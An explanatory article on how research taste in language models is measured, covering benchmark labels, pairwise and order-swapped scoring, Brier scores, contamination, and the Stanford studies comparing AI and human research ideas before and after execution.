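# Research taste in language models: how well they generate ideas and judge experiments

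## What research taste is and how it can be measured

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. Scientists mostly use the term to explain why some colleagues' projects turn out well more often than expected by chance. Between 2024 and 2026, a growing number of studies tried to measure this ability in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can now draft research ideas and write the code to test them.

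Taste matters most when experiments take a lot of effort. The only sure way to find out whether an idea works is to test it, so a team wastes less effort if it tries its more promising ideas first, as *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) argues. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental taste by how much computing time a researcher needs to match an expert's score. By this definition, a researcher who needs half the expert's computing time has twice the expert's taste.

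### The parts of the judgement

Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, a talk to researchers at Bell Communications Research, asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. Part of his answer was that most of them do not work on important problems, and he gave the word "important" an unusual sense. The physicists at Bell Labs, where he had spent thirty years, never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success in any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Hamming did not count these as important problems, since nobody had a way to begin. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important", he told his audience; what makes it important is a reasonable attack. On this view a problem can become important quite suddenly, when somebody invents a new method. The great scientists he had known kept ten to twenty important problems in mind while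 they looked for an attack, and dropped everything else when one appeared. (By his own definition those problems were not yet important, but the looseness does little harm.)

Jaffe and Sherburn give a current definition of research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. We can divide this a little more finely with an invented example. Suppose a team wants a small language model to learn school arithmetic from less text than usual. The team chooses a problem when it settles on this question rather than one in chemistry or translation. It must then choose an approach, such as sorting its textbooks from easiest to hardest before training or removing every worked example that contains a mistake. Suppose a first run with sorted books raises the score on an arithmetic test by three points. The team must now choose the next experiment,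 which could be a repeat with a different random starting point, a larger model, or a run with the books sorted backwards. Eventually it must decide that it has enough evidence to publish or to give up. Hamming's view that great scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead and doubt it enough to notice its faults applies to this decision too.

A model could be good at one of these choices and poor at another, so it matters which of them a test covers. TasteVal fixes the problem in advance and tests only how the model designs experiments and what it concludes from them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives the model a recent paper and lets it decide what to test. Researchers often find out within days that an experiment was badly designed, but they may take years to find out that a problem was badly chosen, so good records of problem choice are hard to collect.

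### Three kinds of label

There is no answer key for whether a research project was worth doing, so anyone scoring a judge of research, human or model, must pick some record to serve as the right answer. This record is called the label. Studies of taste take their labels from what researchers choose or prefer, how other people receive the finished work, or what happens when somebody runs the experiment.

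*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows a model two proposals in AI safety research and checks whether it picks the one that experienced researchers preferred. A proposal is a written research idea with its motivation, method and experiment plan, before anyone carries it out. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) uses choices that researchers have already made. The model chooses between a direction for future work that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible direction from a similar paper. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals that models write from the literature up to the end of 2025 with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. All of these measure agreement with researchers, and a model that disagrees may still be right. Trehan and Chopra therefore record a divergence, not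 an error, when a model consistently prefers the direction that the authors did not recommend.

Labels based on a paper's reception include acceptance by a journal or conference, and citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and treats citations as the community's feedback on that potential. Such labels are easy to gather in very large numbers, but citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the laboratory's fame.

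An outcome label requires someone to run the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* pairs competing ideas for the same goal and labels the one that scored better on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) take their labels from the logs of research agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out several steps of research by themselves. One of their methods is to find two attempts at the same task that began the same way and then diverged, and to label the direction that ended better as the right answer. The attempts must share a beginning because an outcome depends on execution (writing the code, running the experiments, reporting the results) as well as on the idea. A good idea with a bug in its code would otherwise be labeled as bad. Jaffe and Sherburn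 address the same problem by having one fixed coding model run everyone's experiments, including the human experts'.

The labels can easily disagree. Suppose five senior researchers compare the proposal to sort the textbooks with a rival proposal to remove their mistakes. Four prefer removing mistakes, because they remember earlier attempts at sorting that failed. The team runs both experiments, and sorting wins by 61 points to 58. Three years later, the paper on sorting has 12 citations and the paper on removing mistakes has 400, because other groups found the corrected textbooks useful for work unrelated to arithmetic. A model that favoured sorting is right by the outcome label but wrong by the preference and citation labels. The acceptance label could also disagree with the citation label, since reviewers might have accepted the paper on sorting and rejected the other for lack of novelty.

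The outcome is no truer a label than the others. The 61 and 58 points come from one arithmetic test and one model size, and the same numbers would be a failure if the team had decided beforehand to require a gain of five points. An experiment can also succeed because its success was never in doubt, in which case a correct forecast doesn't show that the experiment was worth running. A model could be excellent at outcome prediction, i.e. forecasting results without running anything, and still choose dull questions.

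### Pairwise accuracy

In many tests of taste, a judge picks the better of two options. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's choice matches the label. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, apply this measure to pairs of designs, such as posters or book covers, but their precautions also apply to research. If the better option comes first in 90 of 100 pairs, a program that always answers "first" scores 90%, so the test's builder must randomize the order within each pair. Wu and colleagues also remove words from file names that would give the answer away.

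Even with fair pairs, a judge who tosses a coin will rarely score exactly 50%. The standard error measures the typical size of the deviation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent pairs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is one half, this is 7.1 percentage points for 50 pairs and 1.6 points for 1,000. About 95% of the coin-tosser's scores fall within two standard errors of the average, or between 36% and 64% on 50 pairs and between 47% and 53% on 1,000. A score of 60% on 50 pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge is better than chance, because a coin-tosser scores at least that high about one time in ten. The same score on 1,000 pairs practically rules out luck. Real tests fall between these sizes. TASTE has 92 pairs, and the benchmark of Pan and colleagues has 502, so two standard errors are about ten points for TASTE and four and a half for the benchmark.

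The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but often they are not. Trehan and Chopra draw 80 pairs from 19 papers, roughly four from each, and a model that misunderstands one paper may get all four wrong. In an extreme case, 50 pairs come from ten papers, and the model gets the five pairs from each paper either all right or all wrong. The test then effectively has ten questions, and its standard error is 16 points rather than 7.

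### Order-swapped scoring

Language models often favor the option in a particular position, regardless of content. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from raising scores on average, but it still adds noise. Pan and colleagues and Trehan and Chopra therefore both use order-swapped scoring, asking about each pair in both orders and counting an answer as right only if it is right both times.

Requiring a judge to be right in both orders changes the score expected by chance. A judge who guesses at random each time has a ½ × ½ chance of being right twice, and so scores 25% on average. A judge who always takes the first option scores 0%, because that option is the better one in only one of the two orders. A model that always picks the longer proposal, in a test where length is unrelated to the label, scores 50%. Swapping the order does not change its answer, so it is right both times in half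 of the pairs and wrong both times in the other half. In general, an uninformed judge who picks the same proposal in both orders for a share *c* of the pairs can expect to score *c*/2.

Both papers correctly give 25% as the level of random guessing, but this is a low bar. A model that scores 45% is far above it and could still have no knowledge of research. Trehan and Chopra's reporting helps because it gives separate counts of the pairs in which a model picks the authors' direction in both orders, the other direction in both orders, or a different one each time. Suppose a model's counts are 48, 32 and 20 out of 100 pairs. Its order-swapped score is 48%. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is 58%, because each of the 20 pairs where its choice changed contributes one right answer out of two. In the 80 pairs where its choice stayed the same, it agreed with the label 48 times,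 or 60%, which is the figure to compare with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### Forecasts and the Brier score

In some studies, forecasters give the probability that an experiment will reach its threshold instead of making a choice. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not.

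A Brier score means little without a comparison, usually to the score from always predicting the base rate, the overall share of experiments that succeed. If four of ten experiments succeed, a forecaster who predicts 40% for each, without knowing which ones will succeed, scores 0.24. The table compares this with two forecasters who favour the same five experiments, three of which succeed, but with different levels of confidence.

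| Forecaster | Stated for the favoured five (three succeed) | Stated for the other five (one succeeds) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 0.205 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.273 |

The moderate and the overconfident forecaster sort the experiments the same way, but the overconfident one does worse than the base rate while the other beats it. The Brier score thus measures both how well a forecaster tells good experiments from bad ones and how well it knows how confident to be. The score also depends on how hard the events are to predict. In rTaste, where Kanke compares forecasts with a base rate, the agent sets the threshold for each of its own experiments. An agent that sets very easy thresholds might pass 95 of 100, and by forecasting 95% each time it would get a Brier score below 0.05 without being able to tell which five will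 fail.

### Remembering instead of predicting

None of these measures works as intended if the answer was in the judge's training data. Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. For a model with a cutoff in mid-2025, those data probably include many papers from 2024, and perhaps blog posts about them. If the model is asked which of two methods from 2024 performed better, it may reproduce the published result. Researchers call this contamination. A test meant to measure judgement may then measure memory instead, and the model's answer may show no sign of this.

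The obvious remedy is to test models on papers published after their training cutoffs. Trehan and Chopra use papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the developers' stated cutoffs. Zhong and colleagues test six models on papers from 2026, but only two of the six finished training before that year, so the other four may have seen some of the answers. Dates can also rule out memorisation. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* objected to its claim that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper from December 2025, because Anthropic released the model in October 2025.

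Stated cutoffs are approximate, though, and results can circulate in talks and drafts before a paper appears. A model that can search the web may find the answer whatever its cutoff. Unpublished material is safer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* includes a test on unpublished projects. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them secret, so outsiders cannot inspect them.

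An answer can also leak when the model doesn't remember it. Someone who summarises two methods from finished papers usually knows which one won, and the wording may reveal it. Pan and colleagues guard against this by giving several models only the two options, without the work that led up to them, and discarding the question if every model still answers correctly. Jaffe and Sherburn prefer prospective tests, in which the judge commits to an answer before anybody knows the outcome. These tests prevent both kinds of leak, provided that nobody has run the same experiment before, but somebody has to pay for the experiments.

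## Expert ratings of ideas before they are carried out

Experts can compare a language model's research ideas with a scientist's by rating both in the same format, without knowing which is which. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, did this with 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas. The model dates from June 2024, so the scores are out of date, but later studies have reused the idea generator, the rating scales and the data.

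### Design of the Stanford study

Si and colleagues at Stanford University recruited 49 researchers to write proposals and 79 to review them; 24 people did both. The writers were mostly doctoral students and had published 12 papers on average. Each had ten days to write one proposal and received $300 for it. The writers of the five best-rated proposals received another $1,000. On average, writers spent five and a half hours on the task. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. Every proposal had two to four reviewers, and the organisers avoided reviewers from the writer's institution.

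Reviewers might prefer one group's proposals for their topics and not their ideas, for example if the model favoured safe topics. Every proposal therefore had to fit one of seven topics: social bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. For each researcher's proposal, the generator produced one on the same topic, so each group has 11 proposals on factual accuracy and four on mathematics. All seven topics concern prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions and not its training. Prompting projects need little hardware, which would make it easier for other researchers to carry out the ideas later.

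The AI and human proposals followed the same template, with fields for the title, problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, worked test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in a uniform style, and the first author checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, and reviewers may assume that a longer plan is more careful.

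### The idea generator

The generator runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It first collects up to 120 papers through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, by searching for keywords, looking up particular papers or fetching their references. Claude then scores each one from 1 to 10, according to whether the paper is relevant to the topic, reports experiments and could inspire new projects.

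Claude then writes 4,000 short ideas, or seeds, for each topic. Si and colleagues expected only a small fraction to be good, so they generated many and searched for the best. The prompt contains example ideas summarised from published papers, and the titles of all earlier seeds with a request not to repeat them. Half the time it also contains ten of the retrieved papers, drawn at random to make the seeds more varied.

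To find duplicates, a small program converts each seed into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the vectors are. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1. The generator treats seeds with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, and removing them leaves about 200 of the 4,000. Claude expands these into full proposals. It then discards any that match one of the ten most similar papers it can find, or that need more labour or hardware than a university laboratory has. These two checks remove only about 1% of the proposals.

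The last step is to rank the remaining proposals. Si and colleagues found that language models are poor at predicting a paper's review scores but better at comparing two papers. They tested this on 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, converted into the proposal format. Given one accepted and one rejected submission, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The conference had announced its decisions before Claude's training data ended, so memorization may have helped. The generator uses these comparisons in a five-round tournament. Each round pairs proposals with similar records, and the one Claude picks gains a point. The proposals with the most points went to the reviewers.

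The reviewers also rated a third group of proposals, which the first author picked by hand as the best of the generator's output. Only about one in three of these were also among the tournament's top choices.

One example of the output is a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which aims to estimate how much to trust a language model's answer. The model solves the same problem in several ways and judges how well each solution supports the others. These judgments are used to link the solutions in a "resonance graph". The more strongly the solutions in the graph support each other, the more confidence the answer deserves.

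### Novelty, feasibility and overall scores

The reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on five scales. For feasibility, they judged whether a typical doctoral student could carry out the project in one to two months. The table gives the averages over all reviews.

| Score | Human | AI | AI, reranked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
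| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the review form, a novelty score of 5 means that an idea differs from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and 6 means that it probably differs enough. Human proposals averaged just under 5, and AI proposals averaged between 5 and 6. Each of the three groups had an average overall score below 6, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold of a major conference.

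Si and colleagues tested these differences in three ways. The first and simplest test counts every review as a separate observation, but reviews of the same proposal are not independent. The second therefore averages the reviews of each proposal and compares the 49 proposals in one group with the 49 in another. The third accounts for differences in how strict reviewers are. For each reviewer who scored both human and AI proposals, it subtracts their average score for the human proposals from their average for the AI ones. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values below compare each AI group with the human group and are corrected for making several comparisons at once.

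| Score | AI, by review | AI, by proposal | AI, by reviewer | Reranked, by review | Reranked, by proposal | Reranked, by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | <0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Excitement | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Feasibility | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
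| Overall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The difference in novelty is significant in all three tests and similar in size: 0.80 points by review, 0.76 by proposal and 0.94 by reviewer. The evidence on excitement is weaker, because the AI group's lead is not significant in the test by proposal. In overall quality, only the reranked group scores significantly higher than the human proposals, and only in two of the three tests.

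According to the paper's abstract, reviewers judged the AI ideas slightly weaker on feasibility. Their average scores were lower, but the difference was not significant in any test. When analyzed by proposal, the gap is 0.23 points with a standard error of about 0.28, so the AI proposals could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 points less feasible to 0.3 points more feasible. Si and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the study was too small to settle this, and a later survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), reports the feasibility result as not significant.

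Noise in the ratings makes such a gap hard to detect. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split the reviewers of each human and AI proposal at random into two sets and compared the sets' average scores. The correlation was 0.26 for novelty and only 0.12 for feasibility, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the ranking. (The language-model judges that the Stanford team tried agreed with the reviewers even less than the reviewers agreed with one another.)

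### Typical human ideas against selected AI ideas

The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and 12 had it before the study. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, so Si and colleagues describe the human proposals as roughly median. The AI proposals, by contrast, were chosen by a tournament from about 1,400 candidates (seven topics with about 200 distinct seeds each), and the reviewers saw 49 of them, or about 3.5%.

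Whether this comparison is unfair depends on the question. It is realistic for a laboratory that wants ideas, because the laboratory can run the generator overnight and keep the best few, but can't ask a doctoral student for 200 proposals. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model's best ideas match a good researcher's best ideas. To address that second question, the Stanford team stored AI ideas on 23 further topics in July 2024, to compare with the papers that EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, would accept later that year.

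Across the reviews, overall scores correlate strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers who won't have to run the experiments can ignore practical obstacles, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a project would go well.

Yet the AI proposals gained little from their novelty. Overall scores usually rise with novelty, and at the usual rate a 0.80-point lead in novelty would have meant a lead of about 0.6 points overall. The actual lead was 0.17, so the reviewers must have marked the AI proposals down for other reasons. Their comments suggest these were vague implementation details, unsuitable datasets, missing comparisons with existing methods and unrealistic assumptions. One proposal involved further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, although the generator had instructions to consider feasibility. The reviewers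 found the human proposals closer to existing work and to the field's common problems, and often expected them to work but not to produce a breakthrough.

The reranked group may be the most informative about research taste, because its proposals came from the same generator as the AI group's and differed only in being chosen by hand. This raised the overall score from 4.85 to 5.34, a larger difference than the one between the AI and human groups. The result fits a model that could generate better ideas than it could pick out. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the gap is just under two standard errors when we count by proposal, and one person made all the choices.

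### Repetition among the seeds

The generator writes thousands of ideas and keeps the best, which works only if the ideas differ. About 95% of the seed ideas were duplicates, even though each prompt included the earlier titles and an instruction to write something new. The share of new ideas fell with every batch, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at about 200 per topic, so another 4,000 seeds would mostly have been repeats.

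Even 200 may be too high, because the count depends on the similarity threshold. One seed idea on uncertainty, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", has a language model consider several answers at once, each with its own confidence. Its nearest neighbour, "Quantum Superposition Prompting", uses the same physics metaphor for much the same purpose. Their similarity is 0.77, so they counted as two ideas. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" have a similarity of 0.81 and counted as one.

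A reviewer who reads a single proposal cannot notice that a generator repeats itself. A quantum metaphor may seem original the first time, but it would not by the tenth. The novelty scores therefore describe only individual proposals, and researchers who all relied on the same generator would soon have overlapping projects.

### The plagiarism objection

The reviewers could also have mistaken old ideas for new ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly smaller version of the Stanford generator, 4 proposals that the Stanford team had published as examples, and 10 papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers.

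The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed with it. Counting both scores as plagiarism, they confirmed it in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure rises to 36% if it includes claims they could not verify, for instance because the source's authors were unreachable. Only two documents received a 1.

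One of the confirmed cases is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its steps match those of *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who confirmed the match. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to what the paper calls a weighted adjacency matrix. In the Stanford study, all three reviewers had given the proposal a 6 for novelty, and one of them had looked for the same idea in earlier work and found nothing. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. A match alone cannot show this, because a model could also arrive at a known method by combining familiar parts.

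The generator's own check against earlier papers had missed such cases. To see why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each deliberately copied a published paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when given the source paper, but 51.3% when it had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, as the generator does. The main difficulty is therefore finding the right paper. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies the researchers submitted.

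Nine of the 40 proposals from the Stanford generator were confirmed cases of copying. If the same share of the AI proposals in the original study were copies, and the reviewers had recognised them and given them a 2 for novelty instead of the average 5.64, the AI average would, by a rough calculation, have been 4.82, almost the same as the human average of 4.84.

The weak point of the objection is that its calculation assumes none of the human proposals were copies. Gupta and Pruthi did not give their experts any human proposals, so nobody knows how many would have failed the same search. Some probably would have, since the Stanford team removed one of the 50 human proposals it originally collected because it was essentially a paraphrase of a published abstract. Experts who expect plagiarism may also see too much of it. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied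 lowered the score by two points or more. The study establishes that a novelty score from a reviewer with half an hour is not a reliable check of originality, but it does not establish whether the model's ideas are less original than those of researchers.

### Blind comparisons with later models

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared research plans written by people and by language models for eight projects that experts had conceived without AI. For each project, a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan from the expert's title, background and goal. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each wrote a plan from the same material in a single attempt between June and September 2025. Four senior researchers then rated the 32 plans without knowing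 who had written them, scoring clarity, choice of methods, resource planning and feasibility from 1 to 5 each.

The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. DeepSeek's plans had the highest average, at 3.74, and GPT-4o's the lowest, at 3.25. The study had only eight human plans, and their scores varied a good deal, so it could easily miss a true difference of a few tenths of a point. The human plans did slightly better than the AI average on the choice of methods. The AI plans were weakest on feasibility, and they tended to have round-number timelines and too large a scope.

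The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. Liu and colleagues report that the AI plans had their largest advantage where the human plan was weak, with a correlation of −0.95 between the human score and the AI advantage. Most of this correlation follows from defining the advantage as the AI score minus the human score. If the AI plans had scored the same in every project, the correlation would have been −1. The reported value mainly reflects that the AI plans' scores varied less from project to project than the human plans' scores.

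This study measures a different part of taste from the Stanford one. Experts had already chosen the questions, so the models only had to plan how to answer them. The reviewers also did not rate novelty. Liu and colleagues point out that the models were out of date by the time the paper appeared.

The blinding was imperfect too. Reviewers identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, although all plans shared one format and a language model had corrected the grammar of the human ones. They associated tidy five-step structures and a lack of citations with AI, and specialist slang with human authors. Reviewers who can tell whether AI wrote a plan may let their opinion of AI raise or lower the score. The Stanford reviewers may also have recognised the source of an idea more often than the 50% in the small trial suggests. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program using only the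 words in a title could distinguish the Stanford generator's titles from those of published papers 94% of the time.

Many other studies collect expert ratings of AI ideas without comparing them to human ideas. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers removed the future-work passages from computer science papers, had Claude 2 and GPT-4 suggest new directions, and asked the papers' own authors to rate 460 suggestions. These authors know the background better than any outside reviewer, but they may be too generous to ideas that build on their own work.

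Several studies from 2026 use experts to compare one AI method with another. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts each rated five proposals from different AI systems for novelty, feasibility and interest. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) adds a scale for obviousness and asks how worthwhile each idea would be for a laboratory to pursue, which is close to the definition of research taste. For *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026), volunteers ranked anonymous proposals in 24 groups, with three reviewers per group. The volunteers knew that a machine had written all the proposals. Such ratings can help a developer choose between generators, but they can't show how any generator compares with a researcher, because even the best-rated one may be worse than an ordinary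 human proposal.

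## What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A reviewer who reads a proposal can only guess whether the method will work, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one proposal from the earlier study by Si and colleagues. The researchers didn't know whether a person or a language model had written their proposal. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. The change in an idea's scores between the proposal and the finished project is its ideation-execution gap. Scores fell far more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

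### Design of the trial

The researchers named the topics they preferred out of the seven in the earlier study. Si and colleagues then assigned each of them a random human or AI proposal from those topics, so that nobody could pick the ideas that looked best. Of those who finished, 19 had a human idea and 24 had an AI idea. The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, and they spent 103 hours on average. Si and colleagues paid them $20 an hour, plus a $600 bonus for finishing. They could also publish the projects as their own, and several did.

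The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, because a trial that let them replace a bad idea with a better one would no longer test the original. They had to list every change for the organisers to check. One participant received an idea so vague that they had to invent the method themselves, and the organisers ended that project. The others made an average of 2.9 changes for human ideas and 3.1 for AI ideas, most often to the datasets. One AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist.

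Another 58 researchers wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, after reading both the paper and the code. They scored novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, much as the first reviewers had. They also scored whether the methods and experiments were technically sound, and how closely the project followed the original proposal. Human and AI ideas scored almost the same on closeness to the proposal, at 6.48 and 6.42.

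### The fall in scores

Before execution, reviewers gave the 24 AI ideas an average score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness. The finished projects averaged 4.13, a drop of 1.88 before rounding. The average for the 19 human ideas dropped by 0.05, from 4.83 to 4.78. The AI average dropped 1.83 points more than the human average.

Subtracting one fall from the other removes anything that lowers all scores equally. If the second set of reviewers had been half a point stricter with everyone, both falls would be half a point larger and the difference would still be 1.83. The table shows the same calculation for all four scores. Si and colleagues corrected the p-values for testing several scores at once.

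| Score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall of AI ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness but lost 0.63 points overall, perhaps because a finished paper has to meet a higher standard than a plan. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means rejection from a major conference, so the average project in either group would have been rejected.

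### Whether the human ideas ended better

After execution, the human ideas were ahead on all four scores, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If we count each review separately, projects based on human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality (p = 0.01 for each), though not on novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent. When Si and colleagues averaged each project's reviews and compared the 43 averages, no difference was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.175).

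Working back from the p-value for effectiveness gives a standard error of about half a point for a difference of 0.66. The human ideas could plausibly be 1.7 points more effective than the AI ideas, or 0.4 points less. Si and colleagues had registered their hypotheses before the trial, and they acknowledge that they could not confirm the one about final scores. The "flip in rankings" in their abstract describes the averages of these 43 projects and may not hold for human and AI ideas in general. (They also printed eight randomly chosen projects in full. The three human ones and the five AI ones both average 4.1 overall.)

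### How well the first scores predicted the second

Experts' ratings of the proposals were a poor guide to which ones would become the better projects, for both AI and human ideas. For the AI ideas, the correlation between an idea's scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. For the human ideas, it was 0.02 for effectiveness, 0.16 overall and 0.21 for excitement.

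The correlations are too imprecise to show that expert ratings are worthless. With 24 projects, two unrelated sets of scores will often have a correlation as far from zero as 0.3, so even the negative figure for excitement may be due to chance. The first study's reviewers also often disagreed about the same proposal, which limits how closely their ratings could correlate with anything else.

Si and colleagues compare changes in scores, which is meant to remove differences in quality between ideas. That works when good proposals tend to become good projects, but here the scores before and after execution are nearly unrelated, so subtracting one from the other removes little of the variation. The gap is significant mainly because it adds two differences together. The AI ideas were 1.17 points ahead on effectiveness before execution and 0.66 points behind afterwards, a gap of 1.83 points.

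Part of that early lead was probably luck. Unusually high scores are often partly due to generous reviewers, so ideas with such scores tend to score lower when other people rate them, an effect called regression to the mean. The ideas for the trial were chosen at random, but the AI ideas drawn happened to have above-average scores and the human ideas below-average ones. The AI ideas in the trial had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.47 for the AI proposals in the first study, or 5.55 for those picked by hand. The human ideas in the trial had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all the human proposals. Across the whole first study, the AI lead on effectiveness was about 0.4 points.

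Replacing the 1.17 with that smaller lead reduces the extra fall in effectiveness from 1.83 points to about 1.0 or 1.1. This rough calculation assumes that the executed ideas were no better or worse than the rest of their group. An extra fall of 1.0 would be only about two standard errors, so 43 projects are barely enough to establish it. The same correction leaves an extra fall of 1.2 to 1.5 points for excitement and about 1.0 for novelty. The AI ideas still fall further on every score, but the published figure for effectiveness is probably too large.

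### One AI idea and its results

"Differential Confidence Mapping" is an AI-generated proposal for estimating how far to trust a language model's answers. The model is prompted to pick which of two similar questions it is more confident about, such as the capital of France and the third-largest city in France. Thousands of these comparisons would form a map of the model's confidence. The method would then locate a new question on the map and adjust the model's stated confidence accordingly.

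The researcher who carried it out tested GPT-4o on general knowledge, science and common-sense questions, and compared the map with two simpler methods, temperature scaling and an ensemble. Temperature scaling, as the project used the term, fits a single curve that converts stated confidence into a probability of being right. The ensemble method asks the model the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. The table gives the results for the map's best setting. Calibration error is the typical difference between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers, and the last column gives accuracy when the model can skip the questions where its confidence is lowest.

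| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy | Accuracy with skipping (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence map | 0.006 | 0.151 | 81.4% | 0.8 |
| Ensemble | 0.019 | 0.141 | 81.8% | 0.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.004 | 0.151 | 81.4% | 0.5 |

The map scores highest only in the last column, and a slightly different setting lowers that score to 0.6, below the ensemble's. Reviewers had expected an effectiveness score of 5.0 but gave the finished project 2.3. Excitement fell from 6.0 to 3.5 and the overall score from 5.3 to 2.3. Reviewers still thought the idea was original, and its novelty score rose slightly, from 6.0 to 6.3. But they had now seen that a much simpler method did about as well.

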